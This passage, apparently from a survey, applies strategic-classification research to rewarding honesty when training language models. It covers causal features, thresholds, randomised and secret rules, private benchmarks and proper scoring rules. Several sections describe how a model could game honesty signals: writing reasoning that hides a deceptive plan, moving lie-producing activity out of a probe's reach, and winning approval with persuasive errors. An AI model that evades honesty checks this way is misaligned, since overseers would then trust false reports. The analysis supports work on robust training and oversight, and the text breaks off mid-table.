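A trainer who has decided what counts as honest still has to choose which signals to reward. A feature is causal if changing it also changes the target, and correlational if it predicts the target but changing it has no effect on the target. As the software company example showed, records of past applicants may not reveal which kind a feature is, and any method that chooses incentives from records alone has this problem.

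### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that a procedure that always found rules incentivising improvement, when such rules exist, could also be used to discover causes. Given the joint distribution of the features and the target, together with the agents' costs, the procedure would return such a rule or correctly report that none exists. The theorem concerns a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Someone who knew which variables were linked, but not which way the arrows pointed, could recover every direction with one call to the procedure per link.

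The proof takes the links one at a time. For the link between contributions and skill, it uses skill as the target and a cost function under which changing contributions costs nothing and changing anything else costs more than any score is worth. Agents will therefore change only their contributions, if they change anything. If the arrow runs from skill to contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, since the graph has no loops, so no improving rule exists and the procedure must report failure. If the arrow runs from contributions to skill, an improving rule does exist, so the procedure can't report failure. Its output therefore shows which way the arrow runs.

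The proof still has to show that an improving rule exists in the second case. It assumes that whenever one variable directly affects another, some change to the first would raise the average of the second. The helpful change may differ from person to person, so the rule needs each person's original level of contributions, but it also induces people to change that level. Miller and colleagues solve this by adding a duplicate of the contributions feature that is too hard for agents to change. The rule computes the helpful level from the duplicate, then gives 1 to anyone who moves to exactly that level and 0 to everyone else. The move takes no effort, so everyone makes it and average skill rises.

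The assumption holds in a broad family of models where each variable equals some function of its causes plus independent noise. It would fail if, for example, skill equalled contributions multiplied by a random factor that averages zero. Contributions would then affect nearly everyone's skill, but changing them would never raise average skill.

Miller and colleagues stress that these are "not hardness results per se". They add no barrier beyond the familiar one that passive observation generally cannot orient a causal graph, though experiments often can. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for every target and every cost function, including invented ones. A company that finds one rule that improves its real applicants has learned much less than such a procedure would reveal. The rule might reward contributions that have no causal effect, and skill might rise only because applicants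 practice to make contributing easier.

A judge also cannot avoid the causal question by specifying the costs of actions instead. Several earlier papers assumed a cost function under which actions that raise the target cost more the more they raise it, and all other actions are free. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can construct such a function can also determine the direction of the edges in the causal graph. In their linear example, checking the cost of a small increase and a small decrease in each feature is enough to identify every cause, because only non-causal features can be changed in both directions at no cost.

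### Learning causes from responses

Publishing a rule is an experiment, because the rule changes what agents do. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses this to get around the limits of passive data. In its model, each action can change several features at once, including some the judge never sees, and an agent's payoff falls by half the square of its effort. The average change in the target is then a linear function of the rule's weights, so the judge can measure the effect of one weight at a time.

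The judge first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. For each of the *d* visible features, the judge then publishes a rule that rewards only that feature and records how much the average outcome changes. These *d* differences, rescaled to the total weight the judge permits, are the weights of the rule that produces the most improvement. The procedure takes *d* + 1 rounds, which can run at the same time on separate groups, and the judge doesn't need to know the hidden features or the available actions.

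In their toy example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accidents, and each unit of either is worth 1. Customers can buy a new car, which adds 2 to defensive driving because they want to protect the car. They can also learn to ride a motorcycle, which earns the licence but takes 2 from defensive driving by making them more reckless. Minivan drivers have fewer accidents only because many of them are cautious parents.

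Rewarding car ownership raises safety by 2, although owning a car prevents no accidents. Rewarding the licence lowers safety by 1, although the licence is the only visible cause of safety. Rewarding minivans does nothing, since neither action gives the customer one. The best weights are therefore in the proportion 2 for car ownership, 0 for minivans and −1 for the licence, so the insurer should charge customers extra for having a licence. Whether a judge should reward a feature doesn't depend only on whether the feature is causal, because the action that changes it may have side effects that the judge can't see. If the insurer could see every relevant feature, the true causal weights would work for both accuracy and safety.

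*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary retraining can reveal which features matter, though more gradually than lending on the basis of one feature at a time, which a bank might not want to do. In the paper's example, a student's school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the university's visit day both predict success at university. If the university rewards cars, families rent expensive ones, the correlation with success weakens, and the next regression gives cars less weight. If it rewards grades, students study harder and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

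Retraining reveals only the effects of features that agents have changed. Suppose two features raise the outcome by 1 and 2 per unit and are equally hard to change, and every agent starts at zero on both. If the first rule favours the less useful feature, every agent changes only that one. The judge can then estimate that feature's weight from the data, but not the other's. A common default is to choose the smallest weights that fit the data, which sets the other feature's weight to zero, so the next group of agents does the same and the judge never discovers the better feature. Bechavod and colleagues instead place a large weight on whatever nobody has changed yet, which gets agents to try all *d* features within *d* rounds of retraining.

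Both methods require the judge to observe the true outcome after agents respond, as a university does when it sees whether its students pass or fail. Bechavod and colleagues warn that the judge learns nothing about causes from deceitful changes. A student who cheats in an exam raises the score without improving their mastery of the subject, even if the score is otherwise a meaningful feature. Shavit and colleagues add that decisions are less accurate while the judge is testing rules, and that testing is better suited to outcomes that arrive quickly.

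### How responses change the data

In the lender example, a score of 5 meant that an applicant would repay, until applicants who would not repay raised their scores to 5. Their responses changed both the distribution of scores and the relation between score and repayment. If the score had measured something that causes repayment, such as cash reserves, applicants who raised it to 5 would have repaid like anyone else with that score. The distribution would still have changed, but the relation between score and repayment would not. Statisticians call this milder change covariate shift.

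Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, prove that a rule using only causal features faces only covariate shift if the hidden causes of the outcome are independent of those features. Without that independence, the relationship between the features and the outcome can also change. For example, if people with large reserves also tend to have rich parents who would cover a missed payment, someone who builds up reserves without such parents will repay less reliably than the old data suggest. A rule that uses only correlational features faces both changes.

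The milder shift is not always easier to handle. When responses are pure gaming, a judge who knows the original data and the agents' costs can work out the best rule in advance, as the lender did in choosing 7. When responses change outcomes, agents may move to places where the judge has little data. Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated this with a data set of spam messages, making one feature helpful within the range of the training data and harmful beyond it. A method that anticipated gaming but ignored causal effects had an expected accuracy of 91.2% but an actual accuracy of 84.0%, because its rule turned 7.2% of users from good cases into bad ones. Their method, which models both effects and retrains on the responses, reached 92.7%. The features came from real data, but the responses and the resulting labels were simulated.

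They also retrained a rule on causal features alone. It improved over time, but less than their full method, because it did not use informative correlational features. When they mislabelled some causal features as correlational and vice versa, the full method's accuracy declined slowly. Deleting the same features reduced accuracy much more. Being unsure whether a feature is causal is therefore a poor reason to drop it, at least where its relation to the outcome can be modelled.

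### The price of using only causal features

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, work out when discarding correlational features is beneficial. In their main example, a hidden factor works like a coin toss, and the causal feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The outcome is good on tails if the causal feature is at least 0, and on heads if it is at least −0.5. The region between −0.5 and 0 is ambiguous because the outcome there depends on the coin. A correlational feature tends to be higher on heads, which helps the judge guess how the coin landed.

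Suppose acceptance is worth 0.5 to an agent, and moving reduces its payoff by the distance moved. The judge ignores the correlational feature and accepts everyone at 0 or above. Every agent in the ambiguous region then has enough incentive to move up to 0, where the outcome is good whichever way the coin landed. Agents below −0.5 would lose more by moving than they would gain from acceptance, so they stay where they are, and their outcomes are bad. The judge accepts 75% of the population and makes no mistakes. The linear rule that best fits the original data uses the correlational feature. Once agents respond to that rule, it accepts about 87% of the population, including 16% whose outcomes are bad.

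Góis and colleagues prove that a rule on causal features alone can reach zero error in general under these assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden factor fix the outcome, with no further element of chance.
- The score that determines the outcome changes continuously with the causal features, and moving them in the favourable direction never hurts. That direction is the same for every value of the hidden factor.
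- A change of limited size can take any ambiguous case to a point where the outcome is good whatever the hidden factor.
- Agents pay according to the distance they move, and acceptance is worth enough for them to cross the ambiguous region at its widest.

The rule also makes no errors if agents later become willing to put more effort into changing their features. In simulations, rules that relied on the correlational feature got worse when agents put in more effort than the judge had planned for. But the conditions are demanding, and Góis and colleagues acknowledge two of them as limitations: the region must be bounded, and agents must be able to leave it with the effort they are willing to make. In the coin example, the causal rule is the best linear rule once acceptance is worth about a third. For somewhat smaller values, the best rule they find still uses the correlational feature.

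No rule can reach zero error if chance affects the outcome or the hidden factor matters everywhere. Góis and colleagues then compare rules that estimate probabilities, using a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Discarding correlational features raises the loss by at most the information contained in the hidden factor, which is one bit for a coin toss. There is no such limit for a rule fitted to the old data with every feature. Suppose this rule gives everyone who reaches the threshold a 99% chance of repaying, but half of those who moved there default. Its average loss on them is about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a rule that gives them a 50% chance. If it is 99.99% confident, the loss doubles to 6.6 bits.

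Which rule does better depends largely on how hard it is to change the correlational feature. In the simulations, the causal rule did much better when that feature was easy to change, and the rule using every feature did slightly better when it was hard to change. A correlational feature can therefore be safe to reward if it is hard enough to fake.

Agents may also prefer a judge who anticipates their responses. Góis and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, such a judge makes agents worse off on average if they care only about acceptance and what they give up to get it. In the coin example, their average gain falls from 0.38 to 0.31. But a wrongly accepted borrower may later lose the house. If each wrongful acceptance eventually harms an agent by more than about 0.43, agents do better on average under the anticipating judge's stricter rule. Acceptance is worth 0.5, so the stricter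 rule can be better for agents overall even when a wrongful acceptance is still worth having. A language model in training has no obvious equivalent of losing the house, since it receives its reward at once and keeps it unless the trainer arranges otherwise.

The newest learning results treat every feature as causal, which avoids having to sort them. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the relation between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after agents adapt. It also assumes that the chance of a good outcome never falls as a weighted sum of the features rises, and that each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit of change. Under these assumptions, if the judge knows how outcomes depend on features, the number of examples needed to find a nearly optimal linear rule grows roughly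 in proportion to the number of features. A practical version estimates this dependence, and its guarantee weakens as the estimation error grows.

Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, for judges who can't estimate it, the best rule against pure gaming makes no more errors than the best rule for agents who never respond. For the lender, this favours a threshold of 7 over 5. The advice is safe whether all responses are gaming or all improve the outcome as the old data predict. It does not cover responses that make the outcome worse, such as learning to ride a motorcycle. Shrivastava and colleagues leave models that separate gaming from improvement to future work.

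### Sorting the signals

None of these papers discusses language models, so applying their distinction to honesty is an interpretation that their theorems do not guarantee. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as a match between a model's answer and its belief. The answer is part of honesty itself, because changing it to fit the belief makes the model honest. The belief corresponds to the hidden factor. Other signals may influence the answer, result from it, or merely tend to accompany honest answers.

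| Signal | Relation to honest reporting | How the score can rise without more honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Accompanies it | The model sounds candid and gives the same answers |
| Hedging | Accompanies it if the target is the best guess; part of the report if the target includes confidence | The model adds the same caveat to every answer |
| Visible reasoning | A cause where the answer depends on it | The reasoning leaves out the deceptive plan and the lie remains |
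| Probe score | Reflects a cause if the probe reads the activity that produces the lie | The activity moves to where the probe does not read it |
| Evaluator approval | An effect of the answer and of the evaluator's own beliefs | The answer becomes more persuasive |
| Certificate | Guarantees that the claim is true, whatever the model believes | The model sticks to claims that it can certify |

Evaluators' approval resembles the recommendation letters that Yan and colleagues discuss. Giving the right answer may be the easiest way to win approval when evaluators know that answer, but a persuasive error may work just as well when they don't.

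Even a signal that forms part of the report, such as hedging, can be pushed too far. Suppose the trainer wants a model to convey its confidence, and the model is 60% sure of an answer. Lowering its stated confidence from 100% to 60% improves the report, but lowering it further to 30% makes the report worse. This violates the assumption of Góis and colleagues that more of a causal feature never hurts. Hedging is closer to the spam feature that helped within the range of the training data and did harm beyond it. A trainer who rewards each additional hedge should therefore expect reports to improve at first and then get worse.

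An experimenter can directly test whether visible reasoning, or the activations behind a probe score, affects a model's answer by editing it and checking whether the answer changes. If the model stops lying when its written plan to lie is removed, the plan was a cause of the lie, at least in the current model. If it still lies, the plan was only a by-product.

In the framework of Miller and colleagues, agents change the values of their features, but the mechanisms connecting those features to the target stay fixed. For example, whether contributing to open-source projects builds skill doesn't depend on how many applicants respond to the rule. Training a language model, however, updates its weights, which are the mechanism. A model whose lies depended on a written plan might learn to lie without writing one, so a feature that was causal at the start of training would be only correlational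 by the end. None of the theorems above covers this case, which is the most serious gap in applying them to visible reasoning and probes.

Certificates, such as proofs, are robust for a different reason. A proof does not make a theorem true, so it is not a causal feature. Rewarding it is safe because nobody can produce a valid proof of a false claim, as long as the checker is sound. This is an extreme case of what Góis and colleagues found in simulations, where a correlational feature stayed useful if it was hard to change. But a proof shows that a claim is true, not that the speaker is sincere, and most claims people ask models about have no such certificate.

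### Can any signal of belief be causal?

One could object that sorting signals into causal and correlational achieves little, because no signal of belief is purely causal. Beliefs are internal, so a grader sees at best their effects. The answer is part of what makes an agent honest, but a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it matches what the agent believes.

The objection does rule out the zero-error result of Góis and colleagues. The answer can be treated as the causal feature and the belief as the hidden factor. When a model is asked whether a drug is safe, "yes" is honest if the model believes the drug is safe and a lie if it believes the opposite, and the reverse holds for "no". Neither answer is honest under both beliefs, and no direction of change helps under both. The ambiguous region therefore covers every answer, and the model cannot leave it with any amount of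 effort.

Declining to answer works for a model only if the trainer rewards nothing but the absence of lies, and a model trained this way will answer no questions.

However, a signal can be worth rewarding even if it isn't purely causal. Owning a car didn't prevent accidents, but rewarding it still made the insurer's customers safer. A signal's value depends on how agents respond when it is rewarded, which a trainer could measure by the method of Shavit and colleagues. With six candidate signals, the trainer would train six copies of a model, each rewarded for a different signal, and a seventh with no honesty reward, then compare how honest they are. The method assumes new agents in every round, which suits models better than people, because a trainer can start each copy from the same saved weights, whereas people remember earlier rules.

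The comparison works only on questions where the trainer knows what the model believes without relying on the signals being tested. Good candidates are simple facts that the model states reliably when it has no incentive to lie. A model that can tell these questions from others may respond to them differently, so the results may not apply to the questions where the trainer most needs a signal.

The method also assumes that responses grow in proportion to the reward, which is why *d* + 1 measurements are enough to predict the effect of any mixture of signals. Under a KL penalty, a model's best response is far from proportional to the reward. In the earlier example with invented numbers, halving β, which has the same effect as doubling every reward, raised the share of missed lies from 16% to 58%. A signal that makes a model more honest at a low weight could therefore make it less honest at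 a higher one, so the trainer would have to test the actual mixture at the strength used in training.

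## Scoring signals that the agent can manipulate

If agents can raise every available signal without improving, a judge can still change how scores turn into decisions. The judge can demand a higher score, give the score less weight, decide partly by chance or hide part of the rule.

### A stricter threshold

In the lending example, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 removes every mistake, but good borrowers who start between 5 and 7 must now pay to qualify. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this trade-off is general. They assume that moving to features with a higher chance of repayment costs money, that larger increases cost more, and that moving down is free. Every rule is then equivalent to a threshold on the chance of repayment. As the threshold rises, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden on deserving applicants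 never falls. Any threshold that is more accurate than the naive one therefore imposes a greater burden.

Milli and colleagues argue that earlier work mostly considered the naive threshold and the most accurate one, although a judge who cares about both accuracy and burden might prefer one in between. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 cuts the lender's wrong decisions from 20% to 10%, and the remaining errors come from applicants who start between 4 and 5 and still game their way in. The average burden on good borrowers is 0.05, a quarter of the 0.2 they bear at a threshold of 7.

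The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose a second group of applicants pays 1 per point instead of 0.5. At a threshold of 7, its burden is 0.4, and a good borrower who starts at 5.5 would have to spend 1.5 to get a loan worth 1, and so gives up. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap between such groups widens as the threshold rises. Under a further condition on costs, the gap also widens when both groups pay the same but good borrowers in one group start with lower scores. They found that pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid.

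Agents also need time to learn how to game a rule. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations. The researchers suggest that a judge could start at the naive threshold and raise it gradually as agents learn.

A higher threshold can also encourage improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), each agent can manipulate its score, improve or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement both raise the score by a random amount. Improvement costs more, but it tends to raise the score further and makes the agent qualified. Agents just below the threshold manipulate, because a small boost is enough. Agents further down improve if the cost of improvement is low, but no agent improves if it is high.

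If gaming and improving each add a fixed number of points, the threshold affects who games and who improves. Suppose gaming costs 0.2 and adds 1 point, while improving costs 0.6, adds 6 points and turns an applicant into a good borrower. With the threshold at 5, applicants between 4 and 5 game, and everyone below 4 improves because gaming would not get them to 5. If the lender raises the threshold to 6, gaming no longer works for applicants between 4 and 5, so they improve too. Only applicants between 5 and 6 now game, and they were already good borrowers. The lender then makes no mistakes, and the share of applicants who improve rises from 40% to 50%. If improving cost more than acceptance is worth, the higher threshold would keep bad borrowers out without turning any of them into good borrowers.

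Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove in general that a judge who anticipates strategic behaviour sets a higher threshold. Their proof relies on fairly restrictive assumptions, including symmetric score distributions and manipulation that works equally well for qualified and unqualified agents. With the higher threshold, fewer unqualified agents and more qualified agents get in by manipulation. More agents of both kinds also get in by improving, if improvement doesn't take too much effort. In simulations based on American credit scores, which relaxed some of the assumptions, unqualified agents improved more when the judge anticipated strategic behaviour. But when fewer than about a quarter of agents were qualified, the unqualified agents also manipulated slightly more. In mostly unqualified groups, the judge who anticipated strategic behaviour chose a lower threshold than one who didn't.

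The argument depends on improvement raising the score more than manipulation does. If a grader gives a polished fabrication the same top mark as an honest answer, no threshold can separate them.

### Giving the signal less weight

Some judges decide on an amount, such as an interest rate or a search ranking, instead of accepting or rejecting. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that such a judge should rely on a manipulable score less than its predictive power suggests. In their model, the judge wants to know an agent's natural score *η*, the score it would have without gaming. The judge sees only the actual score *x* and assigns *βx* plus a constant. Agents respond with

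*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *γ* is the agent's gaming ability and *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate. A larger weight *β* therefore produces more gaming. If all agents had the same gaming ability, the judge could simply subtract the same amount from every score. Because abilities differ, a high score may come from a good agent or from a skilled gamer.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which *m* is 1, and *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. With the best choice of constant, the judge's expected squared error is

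(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Policy | *β* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 |
| Use the weight that fits the data before gaming | 1 | 1 |
| Refit after each response until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Use the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Using the weight from the original data is no better than ignoring the score. Refitting removes most of the error but settles on a weight of 0.68, which is still too high. This weight is the best fit to the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, but it reduces gaming and immediately makes the scores more informative.

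The judge has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though a regression on the data collected under that weight gives 0.74. If the judge raises the weight to 0.74, agents will go back to gaming the signal. Frankel and Kartik expect a large search engine to find it easier to keep the lower weight than a college that competes with many others, since each college gains by making full use of its applicants' test scores.

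The advice can also reverse when the judge wants to measure some of what the model calls gaming ability. Skill at preparing for exams, for instance, may predict success at university. In the numerical example, the best weight is higher than the weight from refitting if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the judge wants to predict. A judge who values high scores for their own sake, such as an employer who benefits from the work being scored, may also want a larger weight.

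### Deciding partly by chance

Raising the threshold stops working once unqualified agents can reach the highest possible score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with only two scores, 1 and 2. Half of the agents start with each score, only those who start with a 2 are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equal to half the value of being accepted. If the judge accepts only 2s, every agent with a 1 moves up. Any rule that doesn't use randomness is right half of the time. If the judge instead accepts every 2 and accepts each 1 with 50% probability, moving up raises an agent's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That gain only offsets the effort, so nobody moves and the judge is right 75% of the time.

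Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost to qualified agents of changing their features. For a single feature, and under cost assumptions similar to those of Milli and colleagues, they prove that some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives no agent a reason to change the feature. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of changing the feature.

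In the lending example, where raising the score by one point costs 0.5, the chance of acceptance could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 6.

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Average spending per good borrower | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5 | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Threshold of 6 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Threshold of 7 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Chance rising from 4 to 6 | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |

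Half of the applicants are good borrowers, so the last column counts half of their average spending. The random rule is the most efficient, but a lender who cares only about accuracy would choose 7. The random rule also turns away one in twenty good borrowers by chance, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical applicants to get the same decision.

The lender also has a reason to break its promise. Once applicants expect the random rule and leave their scores alone, the lender could get every decision right by secretly applying a threshold of 5. Applicants who foresaw this would start gaming their scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than every fixed rule creates this incentive. They suggest adding noise to the feature itself, for example by restricting what information the judge receives, because it is easier to commit to not having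 information than to ignoring it. In some of their examples, noise makes the judge more accurate and removes a difference in accuracy between groups that differ in how easily they can change the feature.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a judge who publishes a set of rules with their probabilities and draws one at random for each decision. The best mixture can never do worse than the best single rule. On three data sets, choosing at random between two decision trees beat the best single rule when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. They also find that randomisation, unlike fixed rules, stays robust when agents can pool their observations. This defence does not depend on keeping the probabilities secret. Random audits by a checker that can establish the truth are more powerful, because they add information that the manipulable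 signal lacks.

### Hiding some or all of the rule

Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 7 but keeps it secret, and applicants believe it is 6.9. Those who start between 4.9 and 6.9 pay to reach 6.9, and those between 6.9 and 7 stay where they are because they expect to pass. The lender rejects both groups. The real and imagined rules give different results for only 1% of the original scores, yet the lender turns away every good borrower between 5 and 7, a fifth of all applicants. If applicants had guessed 7.1 instead, only good borrowers between 5 and 5.1 would have missed out.

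Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the judge's error when the rule is secret and agents respond to their own estimate of it, minus the judge's error when agents know the rule. Small mistakes in the estimate can have large effects because agents who change their features tend to gather right at the threshold. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must increase the judge's error if the share of agents whose decisions it changes is more than twice the error of the judge's public rule. These agents would all have been accepted under the public rule, so the harm falls particularly on qualified agents. Secrecy can reduce errors when it keeps out enough unqualified agents.

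In a simulated population, hiding the judge's rule from agents raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when each agent had seen only a few past decisions. The increase levelled off at about 30 points, even though the agents' estimates of the rule had become very accurate by then. With data on 20,222 loans from the lending website Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 points to about 4 as the number of decisions each applicant saw rose to 4,096. Applicants who learned from friends on the site did worse if they had few connections. In all these cases, the judge had designed the rule for agents who knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a judge who could predict the agents' estimates could instead design a rule for those estimates.

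A judge can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models agents who start with shared beliefs about which rule the judge uses. The judge then names a set of possible rules that must include the real one. For example, an employer might tell candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees without giving the questions. Partial disclosure can help qualified agents pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same.

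Suppose a lender must use a threshold of 5 and announces, truthfully, that the threshold is either 5 or 7. If applicants consider these equally likely, moving to 5 gives them only a 50% chance of a loan. Applicants between 3 and 4 no longer find the move worthwhile, so the lender's error rate falls from 20% to 10%. Some good borrowers between 6 and 7 go to the trouble of gaining extra points that they don't need. This lender would do better still with a public threshold of 7, but Cohen and colleagues show that partial disclosure can sometimes beat the best public rule. Finding the best disclosure is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even when a single number describes each agent. Cohen and colleagues give efficient solutions for the case where agents consider all the candidate rules equally likely.

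### Random tests for AI developers

Private benchmarks combine secrecy and chance, and the strategic agent is the company that builds a model. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer who trains a model to score well. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that there is always some set of socially important tasks for which the resulting model is worse than one the developer could have built.

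One proposed defence is for the evaluator to secretly pick one of its known tasks at random and score the model on that. A developer who doesn't know which tasks the evaluator has must prepare for every task it thinks might appear, which may include tasks unknown to the evaluator, such as the developer's own private safety tests. The loss to society is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance, where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task and the distance runs from 0 to 1. The defence therefore works best when the developer is well informed and overestimates how many tasks the evaluator has.

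A score from one task is noisy, so an evaluator may prefer to use *k* tasks in each round. The variance of the score then falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, but the developer learns more about the evaluator's tasks. If the developer's beliefs start out matching the tasks' real importance, the loss after *t* rounds is at most

4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*),

where *N* is the number of tasks that matter. No loss can exceed *B*, so this bound is informative only while *kt* is less than a third of *N*. With 400 tasks, it guarantees something for 33 rounds if the evaluator uses 4 tasks a round, but for only 3 rounds if it uses 40. In exchange, using 40 tasks reduces the variance by a factor of at least ten.

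The evaluator can counter the leakage by using user complaints or audits to find gaps in its tests, then shifting later tests towards those gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with a model of eight skills, fitted to the results of 48 AI systems on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The evaluator initially had tasks for only four of the skills. Without corrections, the loss grew over 200 rounds, and grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then declined. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate. The simulated developer is programmed to follow the theory, so the experiment does not show how real companies respond. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work.

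### Which defences survive training

None of these papers analyses an honesty reward during a training run, so applying their results to one is an interpretation. Secrecy about the grading rule seems the least likely to last, because every score reveals something about the rule and training changes the agent's behaviour in response. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt produces 512,000 scores, which is 125 times the number of decisions that the best-informed applicants saw in the loan experiment of Ghalme and colleagues. Partial disclosure also weakens, since later scores can reveal whatever the trainer left out at the start.

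Randomness can work even when agents know the rule, but it relies on manipulation being costly. If raising a score by one point cost the lender's applicants 0.01 instead of 0.5, a rule that gave nobody a reason to manipulate their score could raise the chance of acceptance by only 0.1 between scores of 0 and 10. Even the best such rule would be wrong 47.5% of the time. A stricter threshold has the same weakness, because the lender would need to set it at 105. Without a KL penalty, these defences rely on dishonest tricks being hard to find during training.

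Drawing a grader at random for each answer also gives limited protection, because over many steps training responds to the average reward. A lie that fools one of two equally likely graders still earns half marks on average. Training favours honest answers if they reliably earn more than that, but it may still favour the lie on questions where the model's honest answers usually fail.

Giving the honesty signal less weight has no effect in GRPO if that signal is the only reward. Multiplying every score by 0.59 also multiplies the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the update stays the same. The weight matters only relative to other rewards, such as one for helpfulness. The warning about refitting applies when there are several rewards, because a trainer who keeps adjusting the weights to fit the model's latest answers may rely too heavily on the signals that are easiest to game. The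 ability to game the signals would vary between questions here instead of between people, since a model can bluff more easily on topics that the grader knows little about.

A trainer can commit to a rule more easily than a lender can. The trainer can fix the weights and probabilities in the training code, and the model cannot react to a change of rule until the change affects the scores.

The random tests of Truong and colleagues give a developer who can think ahead a reason to prepare even for tasks that never appear. Reinforcement learning gives a model no such reason, because it reinforces only answers that receive a score. A company that expects secret tests may therefore train for honesty on a wider range of questions, but the training still has to include those questions or others that teach the same behaviour.

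A trainer can keep one honesty signal out of the reward and use it only to test finished models. The model then cannot learn from that signal's scores how to manipulate it. But if the trainer runs training 20 times and releases the model that scores as most honest, that choice also favours models that happen to score as more honest than they are. This effect gets stronger as the trainer compares more runs.

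## Paying for accurate reports: scoring rules, abstention and self-report

The defences in the previous section assume that agents will manipulate whatever the judge measures. A judge who eventually learns the truth can instead reward reports for their accuracy. For example, someone who pays for a forecast of a 70% chance of rain will know by the next evening whether it rained, and can set the payment accordingly. A trainer with an answer key can likewise reward a language model for accurate answers.

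### Why the true belief is the best report

A scoring rule is a formula that pays for a stated probability according to what turns out to be true. Let *q* be the stated chance of rain, and let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. One form of the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, pays

1 − (*q* − *y*)².

A forecaster who gives rain a probability of *p* expects to earn

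1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The report affects only the last term, which disappears when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7, 0.75 by reporting 0.5 and 0.70 by claiming certainty. A scoring rule is proper if no report earns more on average than one's true belief. Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If the payment is 1 minus the absolute difference between *q* and *y*, the same forecaster earns 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by claiming certainty, and so should always exaggerate.

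The argument requires the grader to observe the true outcome. If the grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, a model that is 70% sure of its answer does best by reporting 0.76, the probability that the grader will accept it. The argument also requires the agent to care only about the score. If users like confident answers and their ratings add 0.2*q* to the reward, where *q* is the reported probability, the best report rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

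Language models raise a further problem, because a model chooses the answer whose chances it then reports. Under the Brier score alone, it can give an answer that it knows is wrong, report a confidence of 0 and earn the full 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. With *y* now equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, their reward is

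*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

If a model reports its confidence truthfully, its expected score is *p*², where *p* is the probability that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.49, and a deliberately wrong one has an expected score of 0, so the model should give its best answer and its true confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues prove that the same approach works for any proper rule with bounded penalties, if the reward for a correct answer is large enough. It fails for the logarithmic score, a proper rule whose score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. With one point for correctness and natural logarithms, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold, but no finite reward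 brings it to zero.

### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model had to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers deleted none, one or both of these, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also trained a second model, which they rewarded only for correct answers.

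| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
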